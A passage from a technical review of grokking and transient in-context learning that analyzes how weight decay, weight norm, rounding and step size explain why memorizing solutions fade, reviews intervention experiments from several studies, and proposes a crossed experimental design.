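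These runs used AdamW with weight decay of λ = 0.001 on the whole network. At their learning rate of 0.001, decay alone would take about 690,000 steps to halve the weights. The runs show that a general solution can fade without the heavier decay on attention that Nguyen and Reddy's network needed. But because λ was still positive, they do not show whether ICL fades at λ = 0. The task, depth and optimizer also differ from Nguyen and Reddy's, and any of these could explain the different result.

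### Fading without a smaller total norm

In Nguyen and Reddy's model, decay can cause fading even when the later solution has a larger total norm. When w falls from 5.25 to nearly zero, the squared norm V drops by only about 28. The background decay barely limits the MLP's weights, which can add far more than 28 to V while the MLP memorizes.

A simplified version makes the condition exact. Suppose that a head of strength w contributes w² to V, and that an MLP that gives every training item a logit of φ contributes 100φ². Memorization is then the expensive way to produce a logit. With separate decay strengths λ_w and λ_m, the penalized loss is

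e^(−(φ + w)) + (λ_w/2)w² + (λ_m/2)·100φ²

Setting the slopes with respect to w and φ to zero gives λ_w w = 100λ_m φ, so

φ/w = λ_w/(100λ_m)

If both strengths are 0.001, w is 100 times as large as φ. The balance is at w ≈ 5.2 and φ ≈ 0.05, and V is about 27. ICL dominates because it needs less norm, as the norm-pressure explanation would predict.

If λ_w stays at 0.001 but λ_m falls to 10⁻¹⁰, the strengths Nguyen and Reddy used, the balance moves to φ ≈ 15.7 and w ≈ 0.00016. Memorization dominates, even though V has risen to roughly 25,000, and it does so whenever λ_w is more than 100 times λ_m. These numbers are only illustrative, because a real MLP's norm need not grow in proportion to its logits, but the comparison does not depend on them. Under selective decay, the later solution needs only a lower weighted sum, in which each weight's contribution to V is multiplied by its own decay strength.

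Comparing total norms can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about a selectively decayed network. The same problem can arise with a single λ if the optimizer applies it unevenly, as Adam does with an L2 penalty. Uneven decay does not explain the fading that Singh and colleagues saw at λ = 0, where no part of the network was under explicit norm pressure.

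## Removing decay or fixing the norm partway through training

Most removal tests set λ to zero from the first step, so the network also has to learn the transient solution without decay. This can change the solution, because nothing limits the logits while the network memorizes. A solution that persists may then not be the one that faded in the run with decay. Removing decay after the solution has formed avoids this problem. The experimenter trains one network with decay until the solution forms, saves its weights and the optimizer's running averages, and continues two copies, one with decay and one without. The copies share the same history up to that point, so apart from rounding noise, any later difference between them comes from removing decay.

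The timing of the switch determines what it tests. In Nanda and colleagues' transformers, the rule on the circle was forming thousands of steps before test accuracy rose. Removing decay as soon as the network has memorized the training data tests whether the rule can form and take over without decay. If decay is removed just before test accuracy rises, the rule is nearly finished, so the experiment tests only whether it can displace what is left of memorization.

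### Interventions at the point of memorization

The first-passage preprint contains the most direct test of this kind. Truong and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 40% of the sums modulo 97, using AdamW with η = 0.001 and λ = 1, and intervened when training accuracy reached 99%. In three runs they set λ to zero. In three others they left decay on but held the norm fixed, multiplying all the weights after every update by the factor that restored V to its value at memorization. Three control runs continued unchanged.

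All three controls grokked, at around 2,000 to 4,000 steps. The other six runs were still at chance on unseen sums after 30,000 steps. If the interventions had no effect, the probability that the three runs that grokked would all be controls is 1 in 84.

Truong and colleagues also measured how far the weight vector had turned since memorization. The runs that grokked had turned about 47° at the switch and went on to reach 75° or 80°. The frozen runs ended at 13.1° and the runs without decay at 10.4°. These small angles don't explain why those runs failed to grok, since a network that still memorizes will usually have stayed close to its memorizing weights.

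The preprint treats the two interventions as breaking different links in a chain: the freeze blocks the fall in norm, while setting λ to zero removes its cause. They are more alike than that. If u is the step that Adam proposes, one update turns θ into (1 − ηλ)θ − ηu, and the freeze then restores the length without affecting the direction. Dividing by 1 − ηλ doesn't affect the direction either, so the weights end up pointing along

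θ − (η/(1 − ηλ))u

The frozen runs were in effect runs without decay at a learning rate 0.1% higher. The only meaningful difference from the actual runs without decay is that the norm could not grow in the frozen runs.

### Whether the norm must fall or the direction must change

The same algebra helps answer whether grokking needs a smaller norm or a change of direction that decay makes possible. Decay by itself doesn't turn the weight vector, so it can affect the direction only through the norm. A falling norm weakens the memorized answers, so the loss gradient has to rebuild the fit. It also lets a step of a given length turn the weights further, and it can keep the logits small enough to prevent softmax collapse, the rounding failure that stops learning. The freeze removes all of these effects.

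The larger turning angle is unlikely to explain the result by itself. When the controls switched, their norm had fallen to a little under half its value at memorization, so a step of the same length turned them slightly more than twice as far, but the frozen runs had roughly ten times as many steps.

A rough calculation suggests that the frozen runs turned much less than their 30,000 steps allowed. The norm was about 109 and the network had about 220,000 weights. A full-length Adam step changes each weight by 0.001, which moves the weights a distance of 0.47 and turns them by 0.25°. Fewer than 200 such steps in a constant direction would turn them by 47°, and 30,000 in random directions would turn them by about 40°. The frozen runs turned by 13°, so their steps must have been much shorter than full length or largely canceled each other.

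Steps would become very short if the gradients had vanished. Truong and colleagues estimate that the typical margin on unseen sums was about 800 at memorization. In float32, the correct answer's gradient rounds to zero once the margin reaches about 17. If the margins on the training sums were anywhere near 800, most of those gradients were already zero. But the total gradient at memorization was still about 0.05, so learning had not stopped completely. The logs contain the norm, angle, losses and accuracies, but no count of zero gradients. Repeating the runs in float64 would settle the question and take little compute, since all twelve runs in this set of experiments took 40 minutes on one graphics card.

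The remaining three runs tested a sudden fall in norm. At memorization, Truong and colleagues multiplied all the weights by 0.9, which lowers V by 19% without changing the direction, then continued training with decay. Under the first-passage law, this should shorten the delay by about 420 steps. The median delay grew by 80 steps, with a 95% confidence interval from 353 steps shorter to 419 longer. The prediction lies just outside this interval, but an interval from three pairs of runs is not very reliable.

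The preprint's explanation is that a sudden cut in the norm does not change the direction, which still needs time to adjust. This is reasonable and fits the measurement that the direction settled about four times more slowly than the norm. But the preprint then calls the fall in norm the slower, rate-limiting process, which contradicts that measurement. If the direction is slower, the law may predict delays well mainly because weight decay controls how fast both change.

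The norm also doesn't need to fall in every network, since the one Clauw and colleagues trained without decay grokked at a constant norm. The failure of the six runs is therefore evidence only about this architecture, optimizer and run length. It shows that these transformers needed some effect of decay after they had memorized, but not which one.

### Training at a fixed norm from the start

In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues used the same kind of rescaling throughout each run to measure the L-shaped and U-shaped loss curves. They trained a small network to imitate another network of the same shape from 100 examples, holding the norm at a different value in each run. The test loss was lowest near the usual starting norm, although the training loss stayed close to zero at larger norms. The value of the norm therefore affected generalization even without weight decay or any change in the norm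 during a run.

On an arithmetic task, Liu and colleagues found that holding the network at a small norm nearly eliminated the grokking delay. This is good evidence that the norm doesn't have to be falling when a network generalizes. But the constraint applied from the start of training, so it probably prevented the large-norm memorizing solution from forming. The experiment therefore has the same weakness as setting λ to zero from the start. Keeping the norm small also makes each step rotate the weights more.

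Freezing the norm at a low value after memorization would combine the two experiments. Using the values from the first-passage preprint, the experimenter would multiply the weights by about 0.46 at memorization, which brings V down to the threshold of about 2,500, and hold V there. If the network then grokked, a low norm would be enough without the gradual fall. If test accuracy stayed at chance, the process of shrinking the weights and repairing the fit would be the more likely cause of grokking.

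Liu and colleagues also trained a network on 200 molecules without weight decay (λ = 0), starting from weights three times the usual size. Its test loss dropped sharply late in training, and they infer that the network was being implicitly regularized. Holding the norm at its tripled initial value would show whether this regularization works by shrinking the weights.

### Comparisons at a matched norm

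Another approach is to give two networks the same norm and see whether they behave alike. Minegishi, Iwasawa and Matsuo (2023), in *Bridging Lottery Ticket and Grokking*, trained a network without attention on addition modulo 67 until it generalized. They then deleted the smallest 60% of its weights, returned the rest to their initial values and trained again. In this smaller network, which they call a grokked ticket, test accuracy rose at almost the same time as training accuracy.

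Deleting weights also lowers the starting norm, which might explain the missing delay. To check, Minegishi and colleagues scaled down all the full network's initial weights until its norm matched the ticket's, using the Euclidean norm in one version and the sum of absolute values in another. Both versions generalized much later than the ticket, and the result was the same across three seeds.

They conclude that the weight norm is not enough to explain grokking, but the experiment supports only the narrower claim that the *starting* norm doesn't determine the delay. All the networks trained with λ = 1, and their Euclidean norms fell to similar values as they generalized, so the comparison doesn't test whether the norm has to fall. The ticket also had a head start, because the weights it kept were chosen using a network that had already found the rule with the help of decay.

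That choice seems to be what decay contributes. When Minegishi and colleagues deleted 81% of the weights, the remaining ticket generalized fully without decay (λ = 0). In another experiment, they froze the weights of a network that had memorized its training data and trained only a score for each weight that determined whether the network used it. Test accuracy rose to 92% after 2,000 epochs, compared with 100% for ordinary training with decay. A network that memorizes can therefore contain a smaller network that mostly generalizes.

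The norm still changes in this case, so the result is not evidence that memorization can end without a change in norm. Ignoring a weight is the same as setting it to zero, which shortens the weight vector and turns it. If the ignored weights hold a share s of V, the norm is multiplied by √(1 − s) and the vector turns by the angle whose cosine is √(1 − s). With s = 0.6, the norm drops to 63% of its former value and the vector turns by 51°, slightly more than the 47° that the transformers needed. Selecting weights therefore changes both the norm and the direction without decay.

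### Re-initializing heads and clipping the norm

One test in Verma's study intervened on structure and norm separately, but it measured a different outcome from the one needed to compare them directly. Verma replaced two of the eight attention heads with freshly initialized ones partway through training, usually after 1,000 to 2,000 steps. In a second group, Verma instead clipped the weight norm to its median for that seed. A third group continued training without either intervention.

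The outcome was the peak spread in attention entropy. Entropy measures how widely a head distributes its attention, and the spread is the standard deviation of entropy across heads, averaged over layers. When the spread is large, some heads attend narrowly and others broadly. This difference usually develops after the network has generalized.

At λ = 0.05, re-initializing heads lowered the peak spread by an average of 0.055 over ten pairs of runs, a large effect relative to the variation between pairs (Cohen's d = −1.19). At λ = 0.015, the drop was 0.021, which could be chance. Clipping the norm lowered the spread by 0.017 over 19 pairs at both values of λ (d = −0.41, p = 0.094). Verma concludes that the later development depends on the pattern of the heads, not the size of the weights.

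This is weak evidence about why memorization ends. In all three groups, every run that Verma counted did grok, and re-initializing heads didn't significantly change when that happened. Clipping also reduced the norm only once, like the multiplication by 0.9 in the first-passage preprint, and the norm could move freely afterward. And a p-value of 0.094 is too close to the usual cutoff to show that clipping has no effect.

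### What temporary decay leaves behind

After weight decay is removed partway through training, a network can train very differently from one that never had decay, although experiments that remove decay this way rely on the two training alike. Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) show this in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*. They trained language models with Muon, an optimizer whose updates to each weight matrix have a nearly constant size. In one model with 1.4 billion weights, they applied decay for the first 44% of training. When they removed it, the model's weight norms were 12% to 16% of those in a run without decay, and they had recovered to only 60% to 66% by the end of training.

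Suppose each update has length 1 and is roughly at right angles to the weights, so it adds 1 to the squared norm. If the squared norm is 100 without decay and 25 after temporary decay, the norms are 10 and 5. After 300 more updates without decay, the squared norms are 400 and 325, and the norms are 20 and about 18. The gap in squared norm is still 75, but it is a smaller part of the total, so the norms slowly get closer but never become equal.

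After weight decay is removed, updates of the same length turn the weights further than in a run without decay for as long as the weights remain smaller. In a model with 162 million weights, shortly after removal, the relative steps (the part of each update perpendicular to the weights, divided by the weight norm) were 1.6 to 1.8 times as large as in the run without decay. They were still about 1.1 times as large some 2,400 updates later.

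Arefin and colleagues then rescaled the weight matrices at the moment of removal to swap norms between the decayed run and the run without decay, keeping all directions and optimizer averages. In the smaller model, the run without decay gained 96% of the eventual benefit of temporary decay, and the decayed run lost 97% of it. At 405 million weights, the figures were 91% and 71%. So the norm left by decay accounted for most of its later effect.

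In another control, they held the norms fixed and imposed the relative steps recorded in each run. The steps from the run with decay gave a validation loss 0.022 to 0.023 lower than the steps from the run without decay, while the original difference was 0.017. Most of the gain came from steps taken after decay had ended. Larger steps are not always better, since the same amount of decay starting 60% of the way through training made the final loss worse.

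None of these models had a known transient solution, and most configurations outside the repeated comparisons used a single seed. Early decay also did not help one 405-million-weight model trained with AdamW. The study therefore doesn't predict what happens to memorization or ICL after removal, but it does show that a network after temporary decay differs from both one trained with constant decay and one trained with none. The difference matters little in the first-passage runs, because decay had acted for only about 200 steps when it ended. In a transformer that has trained with decay for several thousand steps, the effect could be large, and a solution may fade after removal because of the norm that decay left behind. Raising the norms at the moment of removal to those of a matched run without decay would test for this.

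### A crossed design

A better experiment would cross decay (on or off) with the norm (free or fixed at its value at the switch), starting all four cells from the same checkpoint. Under AdamW with uniform decay, the two fixed-norm cells should give practically the same result, for the reason derived above, so they serve mainly as a check on the software. Each cell except the control also needs two variations, one with its relative steps matched to the control's in each layer and one in float64.

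The table gives the predictions for a transient solution that fades in the control run.

| Proposed cause | Decay on, norm free | Decay off, norm free | Decay on, norm fixed | Decay off, norm fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit norm pressure | Fades | Persists in every variation | Persists in every variation | Persists in every variation |
| Implicit norm pressure | Fades | Fades later | Fades later, as directions with larger margins keep an advantage | Same as with decay on |
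| Learning speed | Fades | Persists, but fades with matched steps | Persists, but fades with matched steps | Same as with decay on |
| Rounding errors | Fades | Persists in float32, fades in float64 | Persists in float32, fades in float64 | Same as with decay on |
| Later solution fits better | Fades | Fades at about the same time | Fades at about the same time | Fades at about the same time |

The causes can act together, so the solution may fade only in a run that has both matched steps and float64. That combination should have its own run. The first-passage results are consistent with explicit norm pressure, but also with the explanations in the learning-speed and rounding-error rows, because Truong and colleagues did not run the variations that would distinguish them. The results are evidence against the explanation that the network moves to the later solution only because it fits better,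 at least if the network could reach that solution quickly without decay.

Matching the steps at a fixed norm means raising the learning rate as the control's norm falls. In the first-passage transformers, V eventually drops to about 4% of its value at memorization, so the learning rate would have to rise about fivefold. Arefin and colleagues' replay shows this is practical, although they averaged the steps over groups of matrices.

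Even when the total weight norm is held fixed, runs with and without weight decay can differ if the decay skips some layers or is applied as an L2 penalty under Adam. In either case, the decay acts unevenly and can shift norm from one part of the network to another. If the transient solution faded with decay and persisted without it at the same total norm, the distribution of the norm would be a more likely cause than its total.

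A run without decay has no predicted delay under explicit norm pressure, so the experimenter has to choose its length based on the weakest implicit force they want to detect. In the first-passage transformers, the law gives a delay of about 3,100 steps with decay, so a run of 30,000 steps can detect an implicit force only if it is at least about a tenth as strong as decay. Detecting a force a hundredth as strong takes about 300,000 steps.

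Three seeds per cell are too few. Even if all three runs in one cell grok and none in another do, chance would produce that split in that direction 1 time in 20. With five seeds per cell, it would do so 1 time in 252. More seeds are necessary if the delays vary as widely as they did across Manir and Rupa's seeds.

For transient ICL, the weight decay should be changed when ICL accuracy peaks. In the 12-layer network of Singh and colleagues, ICL fades even at λ = 0, so turning on a moderate L2 penalty at the peak is more useful than removing one. If ICL then persists, the penalty preserves a solution that formed without it. If ICL still fades, the penalty probably helped in the original runs by shaping the two strategies earlier in training.
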